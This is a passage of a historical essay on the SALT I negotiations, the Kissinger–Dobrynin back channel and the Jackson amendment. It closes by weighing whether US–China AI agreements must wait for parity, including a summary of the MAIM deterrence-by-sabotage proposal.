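Turning the principle into a text took three more months. Kissinger's first draft barred new ICBM construction after 1 April 1971 and the completion of any launchers after 1 January 1972. *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* reports that on 12 March Dobrynin brought back something close to the old Soviet position. He proposed a separate treaty limiting defenses to the two capitals, after which Moscow would be ready "in principle" to "discuss the question" of a freeze. The two men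 then shortened the text until no dates remained. A Soviet note that spring, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation*, accepted a freeze but left the details until after an agreement on defenses.

In late April Kissinger told Nixon that Moscow had at last accepted the outline. The Soviet Party Congress is enough to explain the timing, since it had ended on 9 April and Dobrynin had been saying for weeks that his leaders could not attend to the matter until it was over. The best case for an early Chinese influence is that American table-tennis players had been in Beijing a week or two before the acceptance, and their visit had drawn worldwide attention. But Moscow had already agreed to much the same terms in February.

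The exchange was possible because the treaty on defenses was to be permanent and the freeze temporary. According to the Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, which Nixon received just before the summit, Moscow could stop insisting on counting American aircraft in Europe and on carriers because the offensive limits would be partial and would expire. It could raise the aircraft again in the next round. Washington got some restraint on the Soviet missile program in return for a treaty that Moscow wanted more. Garrity and Mahan report that when Nixon briefed the Cabinet, Laird apparently pointed out that the two governments had promised a "treaty" on defenses in their letters but only an "agreement" on offensive weapons.

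### A delegation kept in the dark

While Kissinger was drafting letters with Dobrynin, Gerard Smith was negotiating with Vladimir Semenov in Vienna. Smith, Laird and Secretary of State Rogers knew nothing about the letters. The American positions in the two negotiations also differed. Kissinger's February draft would have let the United States keep three Safeguard sites while the Soviet Union kept its one site around Moscow, but in March the White House had Smith ask for four American sites, which Kissinger thought would leave some room for bargaining.

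In early May the formal talks overlapped with the back channel. Over dinner, and then for five hours on a boat trip, Semenov told Smith that Moscow could couple a treaty on defenses with a freeze on ICBMs. Smith reported this to Washington as a new Soviet proposal, though it was very close to Kissinger's own. On 11 May, in a call that the State Department prints at length, Kissinger complained to Dobrynin that Nixon would be personally affronted if his offer were answered through a subordinate. Dobrynin replied, "We are not children. We know who is boss," and insisted that Semenov could talk for five hours on any subject but had no authority.

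Kissinger and Dobrynin still disagreed about when the two agreements would be finished. Kissinger wanted the Soviet letter to state that both would be concluded at the same time, or at least that the details of the freeze would be "worked on", not merely "discussed", before the treaty was complete. Dobrynin replied that the meaning was clear and that going back to the Politburo would take two weeks. Kissinger settled for putting his own understanding on the record. The announcement of 20 May therefore committed the two governments to concentrate that year on a treaty about defenses and, "together with" concluding it, to agree on "certain measures" about offensive weapons.

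Kissinger told Smith the day before. By Kissinger's account, Smith was delighted, but Smith wrote in his memoirs, which Garrity and Mahan quote, that he was trying to make the best of it. He pointed out several gaps, including that the freeze seemed to cover ICBMs but not submarine missiles. He also thought Kissinger was wrong to present the link between offense and defense as a Soviet concession, since Moscow had insisted on that link from the beginning and had only partly abandoned it in late 1970.

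Within days the Soviet delegation maintained that it would discuss the freeze only after the treaty was fully negotiated. When the talks resumed in July, the two sides disagreed about the order of work, when the freeze would begin, what modernization it would allow, and submarines. The breakthrough had ended an argument about what kind of deal to seek, but the two sides took another year to turn it into a text.

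It is unclear whether the delegation would have done better by itself. Semenov's hints suggest that Moscow was willing to make the same offer through the official channel, although he may have dropped them only because the private one existed. Nixon and Kissinger maintained that the normal process would have made the agreements impossible, and government leaks were certainly a problem for them. The historian's chapter *At the Summit, Achieving Détente* calls the private channel both a brake and an accelerator. It seems to have sped up SALT until May 1971, but much of the delay after that came from details the private talks had left unsettled.

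### What Nixon and Kissinger believed

Nixon's secret recording system began running on 16 February 1971, after the original offer, so it captured only the waiting and haggling that followed. Garrity and Mahan count about a hundred recorded conversations about SALT by the end of May. In them, Nixon and Kissinger treat China as a way to put pressure on Moscow. "We can whipsaw the two of them if we play it boldly," Kissinger said in April. He thought the United States could go as far as an alliance with China if Moscow would not bargain, but that the threat alone would be enough. The two men also worried that if they pushed too hard, Moscow's resentment of the new contacts with Beijing would make them lose SALT.

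Berlin gave Washington more immediate leverage. Moscow wanted an agreement confirming the city's status. Its concern was clear from the notes it was sending about Berlin, which had also come before SALT on the agenda on 9 January. Kissinger was ready to hold up the Berlin talks to get his way on SALT, even at the risk of bringing down the West German government, which had staked its policy on them. At the end of May, when the Soviet delegation tried to put the treaty first, he told Nixon that he had instructed the American ambassador to drag out the Berlin talks.

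The election mattered too, though single remarks can be given too much weight. Nixon told his aide Alexander Haig that Vietnam, a summit or China might be worth more politically than an arms agreement. He then told his chief of staff that he had deliberately played SALT down and that it was "enormously important". He often compared it with the test ban, which had won Kennedy credit. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative on the delegation, goes further, arguing that the details did not matter to Nixon and Kissinger so long as they had a deal before the 1972 campaign. This is too strong for the spring of 1971, when they held out for months over the freeze and agreed that they could not accept a treaty on defenses alone, but it fits the hurry of May 1972 better.

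These recordings show clearly what Nixon and Kissinger hoped China would do to Soviet policy, but they are poor evidence that China had that effect. Nixon concluded that Soviet civilians wanted better relations because of economic trouble and "the Chinese problem", but neither he nor Kissinger had a source in the Politburo. Kissinger's notes of his talks with Dobrynin record insistent Soviet worry about China. Yet in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger concedes that Dobrynin's reports from the same period mention China less often and show little of that worry. He suggests that Dobrynin may have reported on China separately. Kissinger may instead have heard more worry than Dobrynin expressed because he expected to hear it.

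Dobrynin took the danger seriously. His reports published by the National Security Archive include a warning that Beijing and Washington would use their relations to put pressure on Moscow, and his reaction to the news of Kissinger's secret trip.

### The price of submarines

On 9 January 1971 Dobrynin asked how a limit on submarines would work. Kissinger said he had no specific proposal and had mentioned submarines only so that Dobrynin would not feel misled if they came up later. In March Kissinger widened his draft to cover new Soviet missile submarines, but Dobrynin preferred a still broader freeze on "strategic offensive weapons". That wording would have included submarines, though Kissinger feared it might also bring American bombers back into the negotiations. The May announcement contained neither version.

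Moscow could therefore claim, as it did at first, that submarines were outside the bargain. It soon asked for compensation instead, because American submarines could use bases near the Soviet Union and Soviet ones had no equivalent. The Americans were also planning a new submarine, later named Trident. On 15 February 1972, six days before Nixon arrived in Beijing, Dobrynin told Kissinger that a freeze would look to Moscow like a way to stop a Soviet program while the United States prepared to build its own submarines. As the State Department records it, he expected the Soviet military to go on the offensive over this. The Soviet view he described was a fair account of Washington's intentions. In the Office of the Historian's *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, from that spring, Kissinger insists that any agreement must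 preserve the new submarine, and Nixon worries that people will think "we got took".

In January Dobrynin had sketched three possibilities, which Kissinger described to Smith in *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*: no limit on submarines, a limit on boats, or a limit on all missiles with freedom to move them from land to sea. Dobrynin thought the third was probably best if Moscow agreed to any, but ended by suggesting it might be better to leave submarines out. Kissinger refused. When the official talks resumed in March, Washington tied its position on missile defense to progress on submarines. Late that month Brezhnev wrote that he would study the American position. Soon afterward Smith noticed a change in Semenov's wording and asked about it. According to the State Department, Semenov waited until his interpreter had left, then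 told Smith in Russian that he had very good antennae.

Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow in April, and Brezhnev proposed the limit of two ABM sites per side that ended up in the treaty. For submarines, Brezhnev proposed the eventual Soviet ceilings of 950 missiles and about 62 modern boats, with the United States staying at its existing 41 boats. He justified the gap by adding nine British and French submarines to the American total, which made 50, and by implying that Moscow would scrap old land-based missiles to offset the rest. Kissinger accepted the numbers, although he rejected this reasoning.

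The numbers still did not settle how many modern submarines Moscow could have before it had to start retiring old launchers. Moscow claimed to have 48 already, and would have had to retire launchers only for boats beyond that. On 21 May, the day before Nixon reached Moscow, Kissinger told Smith in a further *Backchannel Message* from Salzburg that the starting point should be 41 to 43. With 16 tubes to a boat, Moscow's figure would have let it keep 80 to 112 more old missiles. A dispute about older diesel submarines lasted into the summit. Smith sent advice from Helsinki, and the State Department prints his apology that it was the best he could suggest in the time Kissinger had allowed.

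Leaving submarines out in 1971 probably meant that the United States had to concede somewhat more to include them in 1972. The Soviet submarine force was still growing, and Moscow could demand something in return for a concession that it regarded as new. But the United States was building no missile submarines at the time, so it gained something from any ceiling, and nobody knows whether Moscow would have agreed to a lower one in 1971. The stronger complaint is about how the last terms were settled. *America's Cold Warrior* argues that Kissinger was bound to give something up once he had arrived in Moscow without a finished deal. The specialists who might have helped were in Helsinki. Kissinger summoned Smith and Nitze at the last minute. A marine at the American embassy put Nitze in a headlock, and Nitze reached the ceremony after the signing was over.

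### Haiphong and the summit

By then Moscow had a strong reason to cancel the summit. On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union armed, launched a large offensive in the South. In April American bombers struck around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong and hit four Soviet merchant ships. Kissinger still visited Brezhnev a few days later. On 8 May, two weeks before he was due in Moscow, Nixon announced that the United States was mining Haiphong harbor. He had expected Moscow to cancel the summit and had told Kissinger that the meeting could not be the primary consideration. The Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018) conflates the April raids with the mining.

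The Soviet government protested the mining but kept the summit date. On 19 May, eleven days after the mining, Kissinger (1972) passed on to Smith a strong Soviet complaint that the American delegation was taking too long over the remaining issues, and asked for a final text by the 24th.

Several reasons for this are plausible. The West German parliament was to vote on 17 May on treaties accepting the postwar borders in Eastern Europe. Moscow had sought this acceptance for decades, and a crisis with Washington could have led parliament to reject the treaties. According to Dobrynin's memoirs, the Soviet leadership was divided but decided not to give Hanoi a veto over relations with the United States. The National Security Council staff thought Moscow's main strategic concern was Safeguard, and the treaty that would stop it was nearly complete. Brezhnev had also committed himself personally.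 According to the State Department, Dobrynin had said the previous autumn that the leadership firmly intended to sign at the summit.

China was another reason for Moscow not to cancel the summit. Nixon had been to Beijing in February, and a cancellation would have left the Chinese as the only communist great power on speaking terms with him. The same staff paper called China Moscow's "most urgent, intractable problem" and described showing off a special relationship with Washington as a Soviet motive all along. But this was an American interpretation, and the German vote alone would have been a good reason to keep quiet until 17 May. After that date, the other reasons were enough to prevent a cancellation.

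### What China can explain

The opening to China probably did the most to bring about the summit. Moscow had shown little urgency about a meeting in 1971, but it issued an invitation within about four weeks of 15 July, when Kissinger's trip to China became public. A summit had been under discussion for months, so Moscow might have issued the invitation anyway, but the sudden change of pace is hard to explain otherwise. The summit gave both sides a deadline, and as it approached they resolved the submarine dispute, which had been stalled since the previous summer. Without that deadline, the signing could easily have slipped by months, perhaps past the American election.

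China may also have affected what the ABM Treaty allowed. In late 1971 Dobrynin suggested to Kissinger that China was the chief reason for the Soviet missile defense program. A system that could stop only a few warheads was useless against the United States but had some value against China's much smaller force. Smith believed that Moscow would accept a ban on all missile defenses, but Dobrynin, according to the State Department's account, asked Kissinger not to propose one. He said Soviet negotiators were discussing it only to avoid being blamed for refusing. This counts against Podvig's view that a complete ban might have been possible.

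The central exchange of May 1971 can be explained without China. Moscow had wanted a treaty on defenses since the previous year, and in February it agreed to link that treaty to a freeze, five months before it learned that Kissinger had been to Beijing. Soviet leaders may well have been more willing to deal with Washington because of the troops they had to keep on the Chinese border. To show that this decided the outcome, historians would need Politburo records in which someone argues for the freeze on those grounds.

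## Equal numbers and the Senate: the Jackson amendment

Neither agreement was in force when Nixon flew home from Moscow, because he still needed the consent of Congress. He got it within four months, by overwhelming majorities. But Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, objected that the Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States, and he persuaded the Senate to ask for equal numbers in any later treaty.

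### Why only one of them was a treaty

Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, went to the Senate for such a vote. Secretary of State Rogers recommended making the freeze on launchers an executive agreement, which a president concludes without a treaty vote. In the State Department's letter to Nixon, he justified this by describing the freeze as "limited in scope and time" and as a stopgap until the two sides could negotiate a fuller treaty. Both houses would approve the agreement by joint resolution, which takes a simple majority in each.

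Nixon could not have left Congress out altogether. The 1961 law that created ACDA bars anyone from obliging the United States "to disarm or to reduce or to limit" its forces except under the treaty power or with further legislation. According to the Justice Department's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972), Congress wrote this clause to stop presidents from making arms agreements on their own. The White House had asked whether the two governments could start observing both accords before Congress voted. The department's lawyers said yes, since Nixon was asking for approval, though they admitted that there was "a technical argument to the contrary". Laird had already suspended work on the missile-defense site in Montana.

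| Date in 1972 | Who voted | On what | For–against | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Senate Foreign Relations Committee | Both agreements | Unanimous | U.S. Army |
| 3 August | Senate | ABM Treaty | 88–2 | U.S. Army |
| 18 August | House | Interim Agreement | 330–7 | Voteview |
| 14 September | Senate | Jackson amendment | 56–35 | Voteview |
| 14 September | Senate | Interim Agreement, with the amendment | 88–2 | Voteview |
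| 25 September | House | The Senate's version | 308–4 | Voteview |

The Interim Agreement won the votes of far more than two-thirds of the Senate, so the difference between the two routes did not matter. Nixon approved the agreement on 30 September.

### Launchers against warheads

J. Philip Rogers, in a chapter of Purvis and Baker's *Legislating Foreign Policy* (1984), dates Jackson's attack to 13 June, when the senator finally learned the terms. The first of Jackson's two complaints was that the Soviet Union could have 648 more launchers than the United States, which had still been ahead when SALT opened in 1969.

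The second complaint was about throw weight, or payload. The freeze let the Soviet Union keep about 300 silos for the SS-9 and barred the United States from building any for a missile of that class. By Spiers's estimate of what the largest Soviet missile could lift, 300 SS-9s could carry as much as 2,100 Minutemen, and the United States had 1,000.

The administration replied that the United States was well ahead in warheads and long-range bombers, had bases close to the Soviet Union, and had better technology. It also argued that the United States gave up nothing by accepting the freeze. The Soviet Union was still building missiles, but notes that Kissinger's office prepared in May 1972 say the U.S. government had "no intention" of building more land-based missiles and did not expect its new submarine missiles until the 1980s.

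Both sides had their facts right.

| Item | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet number per 100 American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers under the freeze | 1,710 | 2,358 | 138 |
| The same launchers plus heavy bombers | 2,167 | 2,515 | 116 |
| Silos for modern heavy missiles | 0 | about 300 | |
| Warheads, by the Pentagon's estimate for mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 | 44 |

Adding bombers (using Norris and Cochran's figures for the end of 1972) narrows the Soviet lead but does not remove it, while the United States leads if warheads are counted instead.

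Jackson and the administration were also thinking about different years. The administration counted warheads, which show what a force can do now, while Jackson looked at payload, which shows how many warheads it might carry later. The Soviets could copy the MIRVs that gave the United States its lead in warheads, but the United States had just agreed not to match the size of the missiles that gave the Soviets their lead in payload. A Baltimore Sun editorial, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), quotes Jackson as saying, "You cannot freeze technology." (The editorial puts the Soviet launcher total at 2,130, well below the official estimate.) The administration's count was the better guide for the five years the agreement was supposed to last, but Jackson's was better for the 1980s, at least for land-based missiles.

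Jackson was soon proved right about one weakness in the agreement. The Soviets had never accepted the American definition of a heavy missile, which was based on volume. In 1974 they began replacing their SS-11s with the SS-19, which was more than 60 percent larger by volume, according to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979). The foundation was arguing against the next treaty, but Rogers's chapter also says that the SS-19 was substantially larger than Washington had meant to allow. The missile was still barely within the text of the agreement.

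Jackson's comparison left out what would have happened without a freeze. Defenders of the agreement argued that the agreed levels were better than those to expect after five years of unrestricted building. A critique published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) objects that this argument "purposely ignores" the levels at the start of SALT. But Nixon had to negotiate over the forces that existed by 1972. The stronger objection is that the freeze stopped less than its defenders implied. At its recent rate of growth, the Soviet submarine force would have gone from 503 launchers at the end of 1972 to about 970 five years later, just above the agreed ceiling of 950. The main gain at sea was that Moscow had to scrap 210 older launchers to reach that ceiling. On land, the Soviet program had already slowed sharply. So the administration was right that the agreement was better than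 nothing, but probably not by much.

### What the amendment asked for

Jackson agreed to support the Interim Agreement if Congress attached a condition to its approval. In his amendment, he asked that future treaties not limit the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" those of the Soviet Union. The amendment did not change the agreement Nixon had signed.

The word "intercontinental" covered heavy bombers, in which the United States was ahead, but not the American aircraft in Europe and on carriers that Moscow had wanted to count since 1969. A treaty could therefore give both countries the same number of intercontinental weapons and still leave the United States with additional aircraft within range of Soviet territory.

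The amendment did not define equality. Senators argued over whether it applied only to the total number of launchers or also to payload, and they defeated several attempts to loosen the language. Purvis and Baker's book concludes from the debates that Jackson meant both. The joint resolution, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 92-448* (1972), also endorsed a statement that Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in Moscow, which referred to security interests "based on the principle of equality". Brezhnev presumably did not think this principle required him to give up his heavy missiles.

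In early August the administration backed Jackson's amendment, after weeks of telling committees that unequal numbers of launchers did not matter. The Sun reported that it did so only after the Foreign Relations Committee had approved both agreements without reservations and Jackson had put aside a harsher proposal, under which a large Soviet buildup could have ended the agreement. On 9 August a Pentagon spokesman explained that since SALT ruled out superiority in numbers, "we are recommending technological superiority". The Sun called this confusing, "perhaps deliberately so". If Maurer is right that many of Nixon's officials wanted equal numbers on paper and an American lead in everything else, the statement is easier to understand.

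The administration may not have needed to give way. The committee had been unanimous, and the House passed the agreement by 330 to 7 without Jackson's language. But giving way let Nixon avoid a fight with hard-liners a few months before an election, and the problems it caused would affect the next treaty.

Not all of Jackson's supporters wanted the agreement. Senator James Allen of Alabama, a cosponsor of the amendment, announced that he would vote against the freeze whether or not the amendment passed. In the Congressional Record for 14 September, he calls it "morally repugnant" to hold civilians hostage to nuclear attack, much as Brennan had argued. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, by contrast, voted for the ABM Treaty because it accepted that both countries would remain vulnerable to retaliation. He thought the treaty had removed the main reason for MIRVs, and he was bitter that the Senate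 had just voted money to keep building offensive weapons, as the Congressional Record for 3 August shows.

Consent depended partly on that money. Laird told the Armed Services Committee that the United States would still have an adequate deterrent in five years if Congress approved the programs he wanted, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber.

### The arms control agency and Vladivostok

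Soon after the votes, Jackson reportedly met Nixon to complain about "soft-headed" negotiators at ACDA. Several of the agency's officials then lost their jobs, in what Purvis and Baker's book calls a "mini-purge" that appears to have been Jackson's doing. Smith left at the start of 1973. The evidence for Jackson's part is secondhand, and he may have been telling Nixon what Nixon wanted to hear, since Nixon had overruled the agency on MIRVs in 1969 and kept its director out of the private talks with Dobrynin.

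Secrecy gave Jackson another opening in June 1974. Paul Nitze, who had recently resigned from the delegation, told Jackson's subcommittee that Kissinger had later closed loopholes in SALT I through secret agreements with Dobrynin. Nitze also said that Nixon had privately assured Soviet leaders that the United States would not build up to its full allowance of submarine missiles. Purvis and Baker's book treats this hearing as the point when senators became much less willing to leave arms talks to the White House.

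In November 1974 Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, met Brezhnev at Vladivostok, on the Soviet Pacific coast. They agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. The Soviet Union had finally accepted equal totals. Firmage and Henry point out in their study of the agreement that Moscow also dropped a demand it had made since SALT began, that the ceiling count American forces in Europe and the British and French forces.

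The ceiling was high enough to make equal numbers fairly easy to accept. Compared with the second row of the table above, the Soviet Union would have had to give up about 115 of the launchers and bombers it was allowed, while the United States could have added more than 230. The Vladivostok agreement still fell short of Jackson's fuller definition of equality because it did not limit payload. The Soviets kept their heavy missiles, so two forces of 2,400 could differ greatly in how much weight they could carry.

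It is hard to say how much of the change the amendment caused. Purvis and Baker's book suggests that it worked indirectly, by strengthening officials who already wanted equal ceilings. After the Senate voted 56 to 35 for equality, a president could also truthfully tell Moscow that an unequal treaty would struggle to win Senate approval. Jackson was not satisfied, and the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on the next round of talks describes him as "a constant thorn in the side of the White House".

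### Would the Senate have agreed sooner?

No president before Nixon sent the Senate a limit on strategic forces, so the Senate never delayed one by voting it down. It easily approved narrower nuclear agreements. The test ban passed by 80 to 19 in 1963, and in February 1972 a treaty to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed passed by 83 to 0, according to Voteview. The seabed vote is weak evidence of the Senate's attitude, since neither superpower much wanted to put bombs there. In 1972 many senators seemed hardly interested even in the ABM Treaty. Majority Leader Mike Mansfield complained that so few wanted to discuss it that "we will have to twiddle our thumbs" until the time ran out.

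The Senate could still have delayed limits if presidents expected it to reject a treaty. When all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty, and Johnson could not count on the Joint Chiefs to testify for one that gave up the American lead. A treaty limiting missile defenses would also have needed the votes of many of the 52 senators who refused to delay Sentinel in 1968. Winning approval would have been easier by August 1969, when the Senate split evenly over Safeguard.

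Monitoring would have been hard to defend too. Allen argued in 1972 that the promise not to hide weapons from satellites amounted to an admission that the satellites were not good enough. A president who proposed a freeze without inspectors in 1965 would have faced the same objection with worse photographs, and could not have admitted in public that the satellites existed.

Senate consent also depended on Soviet behavior. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the Senate delayed its vote on the Non-Proliferation Treaty until March 1969, when it approved the treaty by 83 to 15. It would probably have been at least as reluctant to approve a missile agreement in autumn 1968. Senators later approved SALT I's unequal limits by 88 to 2, while relations with Moscow were improving. SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, had the equal ceilings that Jackson's amendment had called for,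 but it met more resistance because relations were bad. The Foreign Relations Committee held 30 public hearings on it, compared with seven days of hearings on SALT I, and approved it by only 9 to 6. Nineteen senators sent a letter expressing serious concerns. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside.

Since 1961 the law had required Congress to approve any limit on American forces. But fear of the Senate explains the terms of American offers better than it explains the date of the agreement. It gave Johnson a reason to ask for inspectors and avoid the word "parity", but it did not keep him from seeking talks.

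## Must limits on AI wait until the United States and China are roughly equal?

Some writers on artificial intelligence treat SALT I as a precedent for the rivalry between the United States and China. If Moscow would not negotiate until it had nearly caught up, they reason, neither will Beijing. One of the plainest versions is China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay from April 2026. The essay's author is hard to identify, since the directory page Reletter's *China Books Review* lists no author for the newsletter except the newsletter itself. (The Asia Society co-publishes a magazine of the same name, but that is a separate publication.)

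The American company Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security holes in software. The author argued that, if nuclear history is any guide, a credible conversation about controlling AI "will not be possible until Beijing holds comparable capabilities". The argument seems to run as follows:

1. Washington and Moscow could not negotiate seriously about nuclear weapons until Soviet forces were comparable to American ones.
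2. In AI, China is now where the Soviet Union was then.
3. Washington and Beijing therefore cannot negotiate seriously about AI until China has comparable capabilities.

The first premise is too strong, because Moscow agreed to the hot line and the test ban in 1963, and to arms talks in 1968, while it was still well behind. In 1964 it refused a freeze that would have preserved the gap. This history suggests that a country far behind but catching up will not freeze the weapon in which it is behind. It may still accept talks, agreements on other matters, or limits that leave it room to grow.

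*Before parity* calls for several such steps before China catches up. Both countries would promise not to attack civilian infrastructure, and would cooperate to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and other non-state groups. When a new model crossed an agreed threshold, there would be a "defensive catch-up period", presumably so that others could repair their software before wide release. The United States would hold back first, because it is ahead, and China would promise to do the same if it ever took the lead. This is a modest limit, so the parity claim is best read as applying to comprehensive agreements.

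### What the two governments have agreed so far

Under President Joe Biden, the two governments held one official meeting on AI, in Switzerland in 2024. That year they also agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire recalls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent technical experts to the meeting, while China sent diplomats who complained about American limits on chip exports. He led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council, so he was well placed to know, but this is one side's account.

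In Beijing in May 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to new talks on AI. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials favored the talks because Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first session took place that September as part of a round of trade talks. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count.

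Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The scope of this agreement is unclear from his remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which would allow AI far more autonomy.

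*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", but it doesn't mention a military agreement.

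These agreements resemble the hot line more than SALT I, because none of them limits how large a model either country may train or how many chips it may own. The two countries have begun talks before reaching parity, but they have not agreed to anything that would restrain either one.

In public, Chinese officials do not make parity a condition. In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for discussing "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A month earlier a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI but was willing to keep talking to Washington. Guo wanted relations based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental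 dialogue* (2026). This sounds like a demand for equal standing, which a country can have without equal capabilities.

Trump has been the more reluctant of the two leaders. In September he said he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In the 1960s, by contrast, the leading country kept asking for limits and the one behind delayed.

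This reversal may mean less than it seems to, because global rules would probably restrain the leader first, which gives the country behind good reason to ask for them. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb in 1946, when only the United States had one. Chinese statements are therefore weak evidence that Beijing would accept a limit that held China back.

### How far behind China is

The size of the gap depends on what one counts, as it did with launchers and warheads.

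| Measure | Estimate | Who made it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of the best models | China eight months behind | McGuire, spring 2026 |
| Time for Chinese and open-source developers to match Mythos | 6 to 12 months | Anthropic's founder, by April 2026 |
| Computing power of the AI chips produced this year | China at about 2 percent of the American figure | McGuire, spring 2026 |
| Best Nvidia chip China can buy under license | H200, from Nvidia's second tier | Bessent, November 2026 |
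| China's own chips and related technology | "Probably many years behind" | Bessent, November 2026 |

A figure of 2 percent means a ratio of fifty to one, whereas the American lead in launchers was less than five to one when Moscow turned down Johnson's freeze in 1964. But the 2 percent covers only chips that China makes. Chinese companies also use American chips that they buy, smuggle or rent in data centers abroad. McGuire adds that they copy American models through "distillation", which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. This helps explain how China can be so far behind in chips and only months behind in models. In November the Commerce Department moved to restrict the renting of chips abroad, so the lag in models may grow.

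Many of the people who estimate the gap have a stake in the answer. Bessent and McGuire defend export controls, which look more worthwhile if China can't replace American chips. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia at the time and wanted to sell chips to China, said the Chinese were "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* rejects that claim.

A lag in months can also be expressed as a ratio of capability. McGuire writes that AI models double in capability every four months. If so, the leader's models are four times as capable as those of a country eight months behind. He thinks tighter controls could stretch the lag to 18 or 24 months, which would make them about 23 or 64 times as capable. These figures depend on the doubling time being right, and there is no agreed unit of capability. But they show that a lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast.

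The most important measure for a negotiator depends on what the agreement would limit. Beijing would look first at chips if the agreement capped computing power, but the lag in models would matter more if it delayed the release of dangerous models. If Washington accepted a three-month catch-up period when China was eight months behind, the lag in released models would shrink to five months. The lag in models that companies keep for their own use would stay at eight.

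A single overall measure of parity may not be very useful. Contributors to the NDU WMD Center's *Power Under Parity* (2019) considered whether the United States should accept parity with China and Russia. They rejected mathematical definitions of parity and preferred to compare the countries by region and by field. China might trail the United States in the most advanced models but match it in putting cheaper ones into drones or factories. *Before parity* suggests that Beijing may concentrate on such "good-enough AI" if it doubts it can control the strongest models.

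Each side's expectations about the future may matter more than any of these measures. McGuire believes that Beijing expects to close the gap and will refuse real limits as long as it expects this. China's leaders are certainly trying to do so. In 2023 they created a commission to direct science and technology policy. Its head, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, is Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Party's top committee.

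### Is there a level at which a lag stops mattering?

In the nuclear rivalry, being behind mattered less once the weaker side was sure it could retaliate. Whether AI has a similar point, past which being behind matters less, depends on the danger in question.

It probably has none for cyberattacks. A security hole is useful to an attacker only until someone repairs it, and the country with the better model can find the hole first. If American companies spent eight months patching their software with Mythos before a Chinese model caught up, that model would find fewer holes. By contrast, a warhead built in 1965 could still destroy a city in 1972. The country behind could still do some damage with cyberattacks, because much old software never gets repaired, but it could not be sure how much.

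Once a model can guide a small group through making a dangerous pathogen, a model twice as capable may add little to the danger of biological weapons. Both governments want to keep such a model from terrorists, whichever country trained it. McGuire, who distrusts Beijing's motives, accepts this common interest and thinks dealing with the risk will eventually require cooperation. The two countries would not have to wait for parity to limit the release of such models.

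In AI research, by contrast, a small lead could grow quickly if AI systems can do much of the work of building better ones. A country that was eight months behind might never catch up, and it would have no level at which it could safely stop.

China also has nuclear weapons. As long as they could survive an American attack, China could be sure of its ability to retaliate however far behind it was in AI, and could safely negotiate before catching up. But AI might help the United States find Chinese submarines and mobile missiles or shoot down incoming warheads. Chinese leaders would then see an American lead in AI much as Soviet leaders saw Safeguard.

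### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described another way for a country that is behind to protect itself. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that a government could sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It might first secretly corrupt a training run, then attack the computers or power supply of the data center, and bomb the data center as a last resort. They argued that since each side could do this to the other, neither would dare to race for dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

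They thought MAIM already described the situation between the great powers and wanted governments to make it more stable. Governments could make clear how they would respond to a threatening project, and put data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. If this kind of deterrence worked, a country would not need to match its rival's models as long as it could wreck them, which China may well be able to do.

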